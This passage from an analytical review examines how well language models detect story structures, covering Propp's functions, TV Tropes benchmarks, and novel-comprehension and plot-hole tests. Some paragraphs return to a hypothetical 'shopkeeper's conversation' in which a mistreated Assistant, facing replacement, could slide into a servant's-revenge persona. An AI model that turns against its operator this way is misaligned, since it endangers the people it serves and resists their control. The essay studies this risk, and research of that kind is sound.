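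The contrast with 25% on turning points is partly due to a newer model, but the tasks also differ. A model can find a glass shoe by matching a description to something the tale mentions, but to find the point of no return it has to weigh every event against the rest of the plot. Arčon and colleagues note that the model took its instructions quite literally. Changing "clothes produced by magic" to "magic clothes" changed which tales it picked out. They also cite Yarlott and colleagues (2024), who used older, smaller models to sort references to motifs in news articles into four kinds, based for example on whether the phrase carried its folkloric meaning or was only part of a name. The best model scored 41% on this task.

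### When the model may know the answers

The collection of *Cinderella* tales includes the versions by the Brothers Grimm and Charles Perrault, which almost certainly appear many times in any large language model's training data. The standard reference work on folktale types also describes *Cinderella* largely in terms of the Grimms' version, so a model may have learned both the tale and which motifs belong to it. A simple check would be to edit a famous version so that Cinderella wears fur slippers and dances until dawn, then see whether the model still reports a glass shoe and a rule about leaving early.

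Arčon and colleagues ran the model on a good set of less familiar tales, 33 versions in Slovene, most of which nobody had classified before. But they compared its answers with people's only for the first 13 tales, in English, because labelling all 110 by hand would have taken too long. So the model's accuracy on the Slovene tales is unknown.

A model that has read about a film in Tian and colleagues' test may remember the plot, but it can't have remembered the annotators' labels, which were new. Propp's tales and his analysis of them, however, have been in print for decades, so a model that correctly lists the functions in "Nikita the Tanner" may be repeating Propp's appendix.

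### Finding important events through prediction

Wilmot and Keller (2021), in *Memory and Knowledge Augmented Language Models for Inferring Salience in Long-Form Stories*, looked for Propp's functions without asking a model to name anything. They started from the critic Roland Barthes's idea that some events are hinges, which you can't remove without changing the story, while others only fill the space between them. In *Great Expectations*, a convict's threat to cut the narrator's throat is a hinge, while the way the narrator's sister cuts bread and butter is filler.

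To measure this, they deleted a sentence and checked how much less probable the text after it became:

```
salience = average log p(following text | story with the sentence)
         − average log p(following text | story without it)
```

In an invented example, the text after a sentence has an average log probability of −3.0 per word. If deleting "the dragon carried off the princess" lowers that average to −3.4, the sentence has a salience of 0.4. If deleting a remark about the weather lowers it to only −3.01, the remark has a salience of 0.01. An earlier team had used the same method with GPT-2. Wilmot and Keller added a memory of earlier passages and a store of plot summaries for the model to use.

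They ranked the sentences of Finlayson's fifteen tales by salience and checked how high the sentences with Proppian functions ranked. Their measure, mean average precision, is 1 when all of those sentences rank above all the others.

| How the sentences were ranked | Score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.213 |
| By the effect of swapping the sentence's position | 0.236 |
| By position, with later sentences first | 0.277 |
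| By the best earlier method | 0.301 |
| By the effect of deleting the sentence | 0.319 |

So the model's predictions depended somewhat more on the events Propp picked out than on other sentences, although nobody had given it his analysis. The advantage is small, since simply favouring later sentences achieves more than half of the improvement over chance. Wilmot and Keller also warn that fifteen short tales are a very limited test.

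Word repetition may also explain part of the effect. A sentence that introduces a dragon makes the word "dragon" more probable afterwards, whatever the dragon does in the plot. The weak result for swapping fits this explanation, because swapping sentences keeps their words in the text. Researchers could test this by replacing a sentence with one that mentions the same characters and objects but leaves out the event, for example by having the dragon merely fly past the princess.

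### How to separate naming from using

A model might fail to label a villainy but still give a higher probability to a rescue after one, just as most people use the grammar of their first language correctly without being able to name its parts. Labelling tests also require skills that have little to do with plot, such as knowing what a screenwriter means by "opportunity" and giving the right sentence number. Tian and colleagues numbered the sentences for the models because the models were bad at counting. Conversely, a model may have learned from textbooks what a major setback is without its predictions changing much after one.

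A study could separate the two by giving the same model both kinds of test on the same stories. Finlayson quotes a good example from Propp. In one tale, a father gives the hero 100 rubles, and the hero buys a wise cat with the money. In another, the hero receives money as a reward for his bravery, and the tale ends. The act is the same in both tales, but its function differs, and each function makes a different continuation likely.

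The researcher would write new pairs of tales like these and keep them private. Both tales in a pair would have the same length and mention the same things. If the hero kills a dragon in one, for instance, the father could have killed one years ago in the other. The prediction test would stop each tale just after the hero gets the money and compare the probabilities of two continuations, one in which he goes to market and one in which everyone sits down to a wedding feast:

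```
preference = log [ p(market) / p(feast) ]

after the father's gift: log (0.004 / 0.0005) =  2.1
after the reward:        log (0.0005 / 0.002) = −1.4
```

In this invented example, the preference changes by 3.5 between the two tales, so the model's predictions depend on what the money is for. If they depended only on the mention of money, the preference would not change. In a separate conversation, the researcher would explain the two functions in plain words and ask the model which one the money serves. The two tests could come out in four ways.

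| | Predictions change with the function | Predictions stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Names the function correctly | The model has the knowledge and can report it | The model can apply a definition, but its predictions don't depend on it |
| Names it wrongly | The model uses the pattern but can't report it | The tests give no sign that it knows the pattern |

The trope account depends on whether the model uses the pattern. A model that failed to name the servant's revenge in the shopkeeper's conversation might still become more likely to continue that pattern, so a poor score on a labelling test wouldn't rule out a persona shift.

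## Benchmarks of trope recognition

Researchers have also tested whether models can recognise tropes, using labels from TV Tropes, a wiki where fans collect recurring story devices. Each trope has a page with a description and a list of examples. The dataset for *Analyzing Gender Bias within Narrative Tropes* (2020), crawled from the site, contains about 30,000 tropes and 1.9 million examples from 40,000 films, series and books.

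### From a fan wiki to a benchmark

Chang, Su and colleagues turned these labels into a test called TiMoS (Tropes in Movie Synopses) in *Situation and Behavior Understanding by Trope Detection on Films* (2021). They took 5,623 synopses from IMDb and Wikipedia and looked up each film on TV Tropes. From the 144 most common tropes, they dropped 49 that a synopsis can't show or that have little to do with the story, such as music that clashes with the scene. They sorted the remaining 95 into four kinds.

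| Kind | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Character trait | Even Evil Has Standards | There are things even the villain won't do |
| Role interaction | Pet the Dog | A villain has a moment of kindness |
| Situation | Cool Car | A character has an impressive car |
| Storyline | Chekhov's Gun | Something introduced early turns out to matter later |

A program reads a synopsis, typically about 900 words long, and decides which of the 95 tropes the film contains. Some tropes depend on motives and causes as well as events. In one Batman film, for example, the sentence in which Batman flies away from the city is easy to find, but to recognise a Heroic Sacrifice, a program also has to connect his departure with saving the city's residents.

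The usual score is F1, which combines two percentages:

```
precision = share of the program's answers that match a tag
recall    = share of the tags that the program found
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

On average, a trope is tagged in about 8% of the films. Tossing a coin for every trope therefore gives a precision of 8% and a recall of 50%, for an F1 of about 14. Always answering yes gives an F1 of about 15.

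### The first scores

Chang and colleagues report that random guessing scored 13.97. BERT scored 23.97 after training on the task, and a system built to predict film tags such as "murder" or "comedy" scored 22.53 at best. Their own program, which combined information about words, sentences and relations between characters, scored 25.00.

The reported human score is 64.87, but people took an easier version of the test. They read 40 synopses and judged only ten candidate tropes for each, answering "match" when the evidence was clear, "similar" when a trope was merely conceivable, or "none". Counting both "match" and "similar" as yes gives 64.87, and counting only "match" gives 49.77. Chang and colleagues' program scored 27.48 on the same items, clearly below people by either count.

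The human figures are also slightly odd. Counting "similar" answers raised precision from 56% to 66% and recall from 45% to 64%. If all the answers are pooled, people gave 19 more correct answers per 100 tags but only about 18 more answers in total. Chang and colleagues may have averaged the percentages over films or annotators, which could produce such numbers, but they don't say so.

### Why common tropes look easy

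Some tropes seemed much easier than others. Every program scored at least 38.58 on Chekhov's Gun, but none scored above 12.36 on Would Hurt a Child, a trope that shows how brutal a character is through their willingness to harm children. Chang and colleagues suggest that Chekhov's Gun has a recognisable story pattern, while films tend to show harm to children indirectly. They note that the programs did better than average on Kick the Dog, a similar trope about pointless cruelty.

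This explanation may be right, but the scores are weak evidence for it, because F1 depends on how common a trope is. If a trope occurs in 20% of films, answering yes for every film gives an F1 of 33. If it occurs in 5%, the same strategy gives about 10. Chang and colleagues compare both kinds of trope with the overall random score of 14, a baseline that is too low for common tropes and too high for rare ones.

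The five easiest tropes in TiMoS are all among the eleven most frequent labels in the TV Tropes data from *Tropes in films* (García-Ortega, García-Sánchez and Merelo, 2020). Kick the Dog is in the top fifty, but none of the five hardest tropes is. So the programs may have been only slightly better than guessing on Chekhov's Gun, and they may have beaten guessing on Would Hurt a Child. A fairer comparison would use a separate random-guessing score for each trope.

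### Large language models on the same test

Su, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Narrative Reasoning Limits of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and the smallest Llama 2 on TiMoS. They either listed all 95 tropes in one request or asked about each one separately. In some conditions, they also told the model to reason step by step by defining the trope, citing evidence and then answering.

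The last column below is an estimate from their percentages. For comparison, the average film in the test has between seven and eight tags.

| Request | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Tropes named per film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, step by step | ChatGPT | 24.6 | 9.0 | 13.2 | 3 |
| All at once, step by step | GPT-4 | 22.8 | 11.5 | 15.3 | 4 |
| One at a time | Llama 2 7B | 8.4 | 97.7 | 15.5 | 89 |
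| One at a time | ChatGPT | 18.0 | 19.9 | 18.9 | 8 |
| One at a time | GPT-4 | 19.5 | 44.4 | 27.1 | 17 |
| One at a time, step by step | ChatGPT | 11.8 | 71.2 | 20.3 | 46 |

(The recall for GPT-4 in the second row is the value that its precision and F1 imply. The paper prints 15.33 for both recall and F1, probably by mistake.)

When GPT-4 had to consider all the tropes at once, 23% of the tropes it named were correct, nearly three times the rate for a random choice. Its F1 was low because it named only about four tropes per film, while choosing each trope by coin toss would give 47. Su and colleagues conclude that the models were no better than random guessing at this task, which is true of F1 but misleading about what the models could do.

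Asking about one trope at a time, instead of all 95 at once, raised GPT-4's F1 by 11.8 points. Su and colleagues take this to mean that models can't handle many different concepts at once, but the results are better evidence about prompt design than about reasoning. Precision fell slightly, and the whole gain came from GPT-4 answering yes more often. GPT-4 also reasoned step by step only when asked about all 95 together. And the one-at-a-time prompt asks whether the trope is "related to the article", which is a looser question than whether the story contains it.

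### Step-by-step reasoning

Su and colleagues tested step-by-step reasoning on GPT-4 using a smaller set of 100 synopses and 20 tropes. With it, ChatGPT's F1 rose from 20.57 to 24.99, but GPT-4's fell from 29.59 to 27.91. The percentages imply that GPT-4 found roughly 88 of 172 tags with or without step-by-step reasoning, while its false positives rose from roughly 334 to 371 with it. A change of that size on 100 films isn't strong evidence that reasoning hurts GPT-4's performance.

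The step-by-step prompt also encouraged the models to say yes. It included a worked example, and both examples that Su and colleagues print end in "yes". In one, a boy who is afraid of his abusive grandmother drifts out to sea in a rowboat, and the answer is that the plot has a Downer Ending. The instructions were to explain why the trope is depicted in the plot, which assumes that it is. A fair test would include an example that ends in "no" and a request for evidence on both sides.

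The models' explanations are better evidence of weak reasoning. Su and colleagues looked at 30 correct "yes" answers and found unsound reasoning in 13. They also found that the models could define tropes when asked, and that adding definitions to the prompt lowered ChatGPT's F1 from 13.2 to 9.9. So the difficulty didn't come from not knowing what the tropes were. Liu and colleagues describe a similar problem with Propp's functions, which models can explain in general terms but misapply to actual tales.

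### Planted cues

Su and colleagues then tried to mislead GPT-4. They split each of three tropes into two parts and inserted a passage from another film that, in their view, contained only one of them, so the right answer was supposed to stay "no". They tested 30 synopses for each trope and counted how often GPT-4 wrongly answered "yes".

| Trope | Part they planted | Part they left out | Fooled, plain prompt | Fooled, step by step |
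|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant Lies | A lie | It is obvious | 63% | 97% |
| Kick the Dog | An evil act | There is nothing to gain | 80% | 97% |
| Big Bad | A bad character | The character drives the story | 73% | 70% |

This is the strongest sign in the study that GPT-4 relied on surface cues. Its false alarm rate on the full test was only about 16% with the plain prompt, so the planted passages probably made a large difference. But Su and colleagues don't give a rate for the original versions of these synopses, and Big Bad may attract more false alarms than most tropes.

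Two of the three example passages are also debatable. In the scene inserted for Big Bad, an oil magnate plans to tear down the Muppets' studio and the heroes set off to find Kermit, so the villain does seem to drive the story. In the passage for Kick the Dog, a man shoves a woman to the ground during an argument, and it isn't clear what he gains. The passage for Blatant Lies is less debatable, because a woman lies about why she has come to town and nothing suggests that the lie is obvious. Even here, GPT-4 might reasonably have considered the trope "related" to the text.

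### What the volunteers leave out

All these benchmarks use the tags on TV Tropes as the right answers. But volunteers tag what they notice and care about, so a film may contain a trope that nobody has tagged. *Overview of PicTropes, a film trope dataset* (2018) notes that popular films are better described than independent ones, and people recognise popular tropes more often than very specific ones.

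A film's tag count can also change a great deal even though the film doesn't. García-Ortega and colleagues found 691 tags for *The Matrix* (1999) in data from 2016 and 1,861 in data from 2020. Across all films, the average rose from 22 tags to 83. Part of the increase came from their improved software, which read the lists of films on trope pages as well as the lists of tropes on film pages. Chang and colleagues looked up tropes by film title, so TiMoS may have missed tags that appear only on the trope pages.

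Missing tags can lower a model's measured precision. Suppose a film contains 12 of the 95 tropes, but volunteers have tagged only 8. If a model names 10 tropes, and 9 are in the film but only 6 are tagged, its measured precision is 60% instead of 90%.

| | Judged by what is in the film | Judged by the tags |
|---|---|---|
| Tropes to find | 12 | 8 |
| Tropes the model named | 10 | 10 |
| Correct answers | 9 | 6 |
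| Precision | 90% | 60% |
| Recall | 75% | 75% |
| F1 | 82 | 67 |

The model made one mistake, but the benchmark counts four. Its recall doesn't change, because here the model finds tagged and untagged tropes equally well. In that case, measured precision is the true precision multiplied by the share of tropes that have tags:

```
measured precision = 0.90 × (8 / 12) = 0.60
```

Even a perfect model would have a precision of only 67% on this film. In practice, models and volunteers probably both find obvious tropes more easily, which would make the loss of precision smaller.

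Missing tags can't easily explain all of GPT-4's errors. If volunteers had tagged only half of the tropes, its precision of 19.5% would correspond to a true precision of 39%. For the true precision to be 90%, they would need to have missed nearly four tropes in five. Chang and colleagues' test with people gives a rough idea of how many tags are missing. When people saw clear evidence of a trope, it was tagged only 56% of the time, though some of those disagreements must have been their own mistakes. People could check this directly by judging a few hundred of a model's "yes" answers that the tags mark as wrong.

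Low scores can also result from missing information, because volunteers watch the film while the model reads a summary. Two of GPT-4's five worst tropes were Precision F-Strike, a single well-timed swear word, and Big "NO!", in which a character screams the word. Plot summaries rarely mention either, so low scores on these tropes are weak evidence of poor reasoning.

### Film video and more recent tests

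The same research group built a version with films instead of synopses, matching 684 films with the same 95 tropes (Su, Chao and colleagues, 2024, *Investigating Video Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models with Tropes in Movies*). Gemini 1.5, working from 120 still frames per film, had an F1 score of 40.74, while random guessing scored 19.54. The random score is higher than in TiMoS because these films have more tags on average, so the two tests' F1 scores aren't directly comparable. The human score they quote, 65, comes from the synopses, and nobody has measured how well people do with the video.

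Both tests also leave open whether a model recognised the film and remembered what TV Tropes or other websites said about it. A newer test of film understanding, *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (2026), includes a control in which models answer questions without seeing the film. It doesn't test tropes, but Gemini 3 Flash answered 39.3% of its questions correctly from 256 frames and 61.1% from the full video with sound. A trope test that uses only still frames may therefore underestimate what a model can do.

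There seem to be no published TiMoS scores for models from 2025 or 2026, though a short search could have missed some. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models, still lists TiMoS as its trope dataset. Two recent papers cover related tasks:

- Flaccavento, Peskine and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Tropes In Short Texts*, report that models trained for the task detect tropes with high accuracy, but in short texts and not whole plots.
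- Zhang, Prama and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Structure in Tropes*, gave models the tropes that fans had tagged in episodes of *Friends*, along with the fans' explanations, and asked for the matching lines of dialogue. A GPT-4-class model got 45 of 50 right, Gemini 35 and Llama 32.

The task in the *Friends* study is much easier than TiMoS because the model is told that the trope is there. Zhang and colleagues used the fans' tags because they consider automatic trope detection still difficult. The large-model scores on TiMoS come from systems several generations old.

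### What these tests leave out

TiMoS gives the model a finished story and the name of the trope to look for. In the shopkeeper's conversation, the story is unfinished and nobody lists the possible plots, so the model would have to notice the pattern unprompted. It would also have to apply the pattern to its own replies, which TiMoS doesn't test.

A closer test would stop a synopsis while the servant is still loyal and ask an open question about what kind of story it is. It would include similar stories in which the servant stays loyal to the end, to measure how often the model wrongly predicts revenge.

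The choice of tropes is another limitation. Chang et al. and Su et al. name 47 of the 95 tropes in the text of their papers, and none of the 47 is about an AI or a character who changes sides. The other 48 may include a trope about changing sides, since that is a common plot. A trope about rebellious machines is less likely, because TiMoS includes only tropes that are common across all kinds of film.

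The nearest matches among the 47 tropes cover parts of the shopkeeper's story. Kick the Dog might describe his cruelty. Laser-Guided Karma, in which a character's actions bring a fitting reward or punishment, might describe what happens to him afterwards. Neither trope involves a loyal character becoming a dangerous one. Laser-Guided Karma was also one of the five hardest tropes for the 2021 programs, none of which scored above 15.22 on it.

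## Comprehension of whole novels

Film synopses and short stories run to a few thousand words at most, but the trope account also requires a model to track a pattern over a long text. Researchers have tested something close to this with whole novels. Models did badly on the first tests, partly because the novels were long, but also because the evidence was scattered or only implied. Some newer models do much better, at least when the question specifies what to look for.

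### Finding a passage and understanding a book

A common test of how models handle long texts is the "needle in a haystack". The tester inserts an unrelated sentence, such as one giving the code to a safe, into a long document and asks the model for the code, so the model only has to find that sentence.

In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) asked models to judge the claim that Emily Sparrow, who disappeared in 1966 in Kristen Perrin's novel *How to Solve Your Own Murder*, was pregnant with John's child. The chapters set in 1966 leave open whether the father was John or Lord Gravesdown. The baby, Laura, grew up with adoptive parents and had a daughter, Annie. In the present day, John tells Annie that he is her grandfather. The claim follows from these facts taken together, but Gemini 1.5 Pro called it false because the text never explicitly names the father.

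Success at finding a planted detail in a long text doesn't carry over to understanding a novel. An earlier team found that GPT-4 Turbo could find such details every time in texts of 128,000 tokens, but when Karpinska and colleagues tested a later version of the model on novels, it got only 40.2% of the items right.

### Paired claims about recent novels

The NoCha test, short for "a novel challenge", covers 67 books averaging 127,000 tokens. Of these, 63 came out in 2023 or 2024, so the models' training data was unlikely to contain much about them. People who had read the books wrote 1,001 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false claim about the same event or character.

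The model receives the whole book and one claim at a time. The claims come in pairs, one true and one false, and the model scores a point only if it labels both correctly. Tossing a coin would score 25%, and calling everything true would score zero. Pairing the claims reveals answers that are right by luck. In one mystery, the narrator hints early on that the first victim will be poisoned. A model found these hints when it checked the true claim about them, but said there were none when it checked the false claim.

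| Model | Pairs right | True claims right | False claims right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 77.5% | 75.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49.4% | 82.2% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.1% | 59.7% | 83.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.0% | 55.3% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.2% | 57.2% | 78.8% |
| Command R (best open model) | 22.5% | 74.4% | 44.3% |

These are the first results, from mid-2024. Other readers of six of the books checked 152 claims and agreed with the claims' writers on 97.4% of them. GPT-4o's average per claim was still much lower, at 76.7%. Its 55.8% is scored per pair, so it shouldn't be compared with the readers' figure.

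GPT-4o got both claims right in 344 of its 617 pairs and both wrong in only 15. In the other 258, it gave the true and false claims the same label. So when it failed on a pair, it usually couldn't tell the true version of an event from the false one.

The NoCha team added 164 pairs from 13 more books in November 2024, according to its project page, *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*, which has a leaderboard for newer models. Yu, Chung and colleagues wrote in *PRELUDE* (2025) that models had "largely conquered" the public part of the test. But that part covers only classic novels, because the recent ones are under copyright and Karpinska and colleagues keep the claims about them private. High scores on the public part are therefore weaker evidence of progress than high scores on new books would be.

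### Length and scattered evidence

For 121 of the pairs, readers judged how much of the book someone would need to read to check them. One or two sentences were enough for about 12% of these pairs, 40% needed a longer passage, and 48% needed reasoning over the whole book. The six commercial models averaged 59.8% on the first group, 47.6% on the second and 41.6% on the third. The first group has only about 15 pairs, so the size of the gap between it and the others is uncertain, but the models did poorly even when one or two sentences were enough to check the pair.

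Longer input alone can make a model much less accurate. Four of the books were collections of short stories, so Karpinska and colleagues could test the same claims with either the relevant story or the whole collection. Claude 3 Opus scored up to 44.5 percentage points lower with the whole collection, although the evidence was the same. The Gemini models' scores changed much less. All the models made many mistakes even with a single story.

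In *NovelHopQA*, Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) varied excerpt length and the amount of scattered evidence separately. They took a paragraph from a public-domain novel that mentioned an important character, place or object, and had GPT-4o write a question about it. Then they added another paragraph that mentioned the same thing and had GPT-4o rewrite the question so that it needed both. They repeated this for up to four paragraphs per question. Models answered from continuous excerpts that contained all the paragraphs. The table shows the average accuracy of seven models.

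| Paragraphs needed | 64,000 tokens | 96,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% | 83.5% | 81.7% |
| 2 | 79.5% | 76.5% | 73.5% |
| 3 | 77.1% | 74.7% | 72.0% |
| 4 | 73.8% | 71.9% | 68.9% |

Models score about 12 points lower on questions that need four paragraphs than on questions that need one, whatever the length of the text. Doubling the length lowers scores by about 5 points, however many paragraphs a question needs. The two effects seem to add up. Gupta and colleagues removed every question that any of the models missed when it saw only the relevant paragraphs, so most of these errors must come from the surrounding text. The best models, o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, still got almost 79% of the hardest questions right.

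The questions may need less evidence than their labels indicate. A model that independently found each of four paragraphs 86.4% of the time would find all four only 56% of the time. The models got 74% right, so perhaps finding one paragraph often helped them find the others, or some questions didn't need all four. The paragraphs also share only a keyword, so a question can combine four details about a character without depending on how the plot develops.

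### What the book implies

A model can have all the relevant text and still reject a claim that the book only implies. In a novel by Nora Roberts, the ghost of the heroine's grandmother plays music to cheer her up and tries to protect her from an evil spirit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected the claim that this ghost is benevolent because the text doesn't say so directly. Its answer mentioned the ghost's helpful acts, so it had noticed the evidence but applied too high a standard of proof. This fits its scores in the table above, where it was much better at rejecting false claims than at accepting true ones.

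Yu and colleagues built a test that depends heavily on what a book implies. They had DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o write prequels that invent earlier experiences for 40 characters from 13 well-known novels. Readers who knew the books well then judged whether each prequel was consistent with the story. For example, one prequel to *The Chronicles of Narnia* has Eustace Scrubb born in London, but a single detail in the novel places his birth in Cambridge. In another, Faria from *The Count of Monte Cristo* studies an ancient Indian medical text in Goa and becomes an expert on poisons. The readers rejected this prequel because Faria never shows such expertise in the novel and doesn't speak Hindi.

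That second judgement is debatable, because a character may know things the novel never shows, and the medical text is in Sanskrit. The readers who labelled the prequels agreed with one another well but not perfectly (a kappa of 0.78), and three other readers matched their labels 82% of the time on a sample of 100.

Yu and colleagues report that 88% of the items need evidence from several parts of the book. That figure appears to count every item except the 94, out of 795, that a single detail contradicts. It therefore includes all 434 consistent prequels, which are hard in a different way from contradictions that span several chapters, because a reader has to be satisfied that nothing in the book rules them out.

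On the sample of 100, the best model had an average F1 of 65.0, compared with 81.7 for people. The gap in accuracy was smaller, with 68.7% for the model and 82% for people. Yu and colleagues then checked the reasons behind the answers. People gave the right answer for a valid reason 79% of the time, compared with 43% to 47% for the ordinary models checked and 51% for OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web.

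Many of the models' right answers were probably lucky, because each question has only two possible answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a valid reason 43% of the time. If it had guessed at random the rest of the time, it would have scored about 72%, close to its actual score of 68.7%.

However, some of the gap may be due to the models having less access to the books. Yu and colleagues tested the models with no text from the book, with about 20,000 tokens of retrieved passages, or with web access, but never with the whole book. The people had read the books and could look things up in them. The results therefore don't show that the models would lose track of a novel they had just read.

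### Memorised classics

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.7% without any text from the books, and its score fell to 63.3% when it was given retrieved passages. As with *Cinderella*, the model may have learned about *The Count of Monte Cristo* in training, so it could answer questions correctly from memory even if it can't follow a long text.

In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove questions that models could answer from memory. They wrote 11,584 questions about 103 novels, using plot summaries and similar material from Wikipedia and its Chinese counterpart, Baidu Baike. They then asked four leading models to answer every question without the book, and dropped any that at least one model got right. This removed most of the questions, and 1,124 remained after all their checks. No model could answer more than 11.7% of those without the book.

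The English novels average over 250,000 tokens and the Chinese ones over 320,000, so only five of the models and settings that Du and colleagues tested could process nearly all of the novels.

| Model | Accuracy with the whole book |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 72.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% |

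As the books got longer, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy stayed about the same, while the other models became less accurate. Five of 100 questions that Du and colleagues checked by hand contained errors, so even a perfect model might score only about 95%. Claude Opus 4 scored 13.9%, but most of the books were too long for it to take in, and Du and colleagues counted each of those as a failure. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well it can follow a plot. When it could search a book in several rounds instead, it scored 64.8%.

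This is the best evidence here that a model can answer questions about the plot of a very long novel from the text itself. The questions come mostly from plot summaries, so they should be about fairly important events. But a single passage can reveal an important event, and Du and colleagues don't say how many questions need evidence from several parts of the novel.

SagaScale came out in 2026, but the newest models it tests are from mid-2025. The other tests in this section use models at least as old, so none of these scores measures the limits of today's models.

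### Plot holes

All these tests point the model to something specific, such as a claim about the father of Emily's baby. Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, instead asked models whether anything in a story contradicted the rest of it. To make a plot hole, they had a model pick a fact from the first act and rewrite the story as if that fact were false. They then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. For example, a knight who is blind in the first act might read a letter in the third. People checked the results and accepted about 70% of them.

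The main test has 414 stories, averaging only 731 words, and half of them contain a plot hole. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 76% of them correctly, the same as English undergraduates on a sample of 50. The reasoning model o1 scored about 70%, GPT-4o scored 64%, and many other models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. On a second set of 200 stories, averaging 2,703 words, o1 scored highest at 61% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 56%. Nobody tested people on these longer stories, so we don't know how much harder they are for a human reader.

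Models struggled with a fairy tale of 2,700 words, while Gemini 2.5 Pro could handle a novel a hundred times as long, but the tasks differed as well as the models. A question about a novel specifies what to look for, whereas a plot hole could involve any two sentences. A story with 50 sentences has 1,225 pairs to compare, and one with 180 sentences has 16,110. More reasoning didn't reliably help. When o3-mini used over 5,000 tokens of reasoning instead of fewer than 1,000, it judged more of the shorter stories correctly but was worse at pointing to the right sentences.

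People and models also made different mistakes. People mostly overlooked details, while models often reported plot holes that weren't there, for instance when a character was bluffing or something magical happened in a fairy tale. So part of what the models lack is knowledge of how stories work.

Models also introduced plot holes when they summarised stories. In one tale, a dragon is in a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so the dragon chases the prince while still asleep. Sclar and colleagues used their best detector to look for such errors in summaries of 200 fairy tales. It flagged 45% of GPT-4o's summaries, the lowest rate of any model. But it also flagged 31% of the original tales, and many of those must have been false alarms, so the increase from originals to summaries is more informative than either rate.

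### Following an arc through a long conversation

The dragon summary keeps the outline of the story but leaves out the step that explains it. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, using a test called HAMLET. They divided 16 recent novels into passages of 4,000 tokens and had GPT-4o list the main theme, supporting points and fine details of each passage. They then gave six models, mostly from 2024, the whole book and asked for a short summary answering a question about one passage. For facts about the story's events, the summaries included 77% to 95% of the themes, 43% to 64% of the supporting points and 15% to 38% of the details.

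These numbers partly reflect the purpose of a summary, since even a person who knew every detail of a passage would leave most of them out. Deng and colleagues give no human score for comparison. Differences in recall between parts of a book are better evidence of lost information, because a passage's position shouldn't affect what belongs in a summary. Recall of details was up to 10 percentage points lower for passages in the middle of a book than for those near its beginning or end, and the drop was smaller for themes.

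The shopkeeper's conversation is also much easier to keep track of than a novel. If its fifty messages average 100 words, they total 5,000 words, about a twentieth of the average book in NoCha. A chat model normally receives all the earlier messages again before each reply, so it doesn't have to remember the story from one day to the next as a human reader does.

A simple arc also repeats its evidence. Suppose ten messages show the shopkeeper's cruelty, and the model uses each one only half the time. If any three are enough to suggest a story of mistreatment, the model will use at least three 95% of the time. By contrast, if a question about a plot needs four particular facts, the same model will use all four only 6% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real lapses wouldn't be independent, but the example shows how a model could fail at the plot of a novel and still follow a simple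 arc.

None of these tests directly measures whether a model can follow an arc, which is a change across the whole text. Each theme in HAMLET belongs to one passage, and a model could describe every stage of the conversation correctly without connecting them. *Too Long, Didn't Model*, by Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, comes closer because it tests whether a model can reliably report the plot of a novel.

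Losing details could even make a model rely more on a familiar arc. Suppose the shopkeeper apologises in message 32, explains that his partner had been lying to him about the accounts, and cancels the plan to replace the Assistant. That message turns a story of revenge into one of reconciliation, and nothing else in the conversation repeats it. A model that overlooked it would still have ten cruel messages as evidence. Its predictions would then shift towards the more conventional story, much as the people in Bartlett's experiments made stories more conventional when they retold them.

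## Plot shapes and endings in the fiction models write

A model that loses track of a plot may fall back on a conventional one, so it matters which plots are its defaults. The best evidence is the fiction models write without instructions about the ending. These stories usually resolve their conflicts, and in stories by older models the resolution was usually happy. Part of this habit appears only after post-training, and models can write other endings on request, though not reliably.

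### Drawing a story's emotional curve

People can judge a story arc by reading, but a program can also estimate the emotional side of it. The usual method has three steps:

1. Score each sentence or passage by looking up its words in a list that people have rated from unpleasant to pleasant, then taking the average.
2. Smooth the scores by averaging each one with its neighbours, so that a single cheerful word doesn't look like a plot event.
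3. Stretch all the curves to the same length and group the ones with similar shapes.

Suppose a seven-sentence version of the story about Mara's goats has these invented scores, from 0 (unpleasant) to 1 (pleasant):

```
sentence scores     0.7   0.6   0.3   0.1   0.3   0.7   0.8
averages of three         0.53  0.33  0.23  0.37  0.60
averages of five                0.40  0.40  0.44
```

Averaging three sentences at a time preserves the fall and recovery of a "man in a hole" plot, but averaging five at a time leaves an almost flat line.

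Andrew Reagan and colleagues applied this approach to more than 1,300 works of fiction from Project Gutenberg in *The emotional arcs of stories are dominated by six basic shapes* (2016). Their six shapes are those in Tian and colleagues' list except "double man in a hole".

One weakness of such curves is that how much they are smoothed can determine their shape, as it does for the goats. Word lists also ignore context. "At last the wolf was dead" scores low because of "wolf" and "dead", though it is good news for Mara. And a program that groups curves will always return groups, even if the stories have no natural groupings, so researchers need to compare the results with those from shuffled text, as Reagan and colleagues did.

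Tian and colleagues avoided some of the problems with context. For each sentence, they had GPT-4 supply three adjectives for the main character's feelings, such as "anxious" or "relaxed", and looked up those adjectives instead of the sentence's own words. This should handle the dead wolf correctly. But it means GPT-4 is rating its own stories, and the adjectives describe what the character feels, which may differ from what the reader feels.

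### GPT-4's missing unhappy endings

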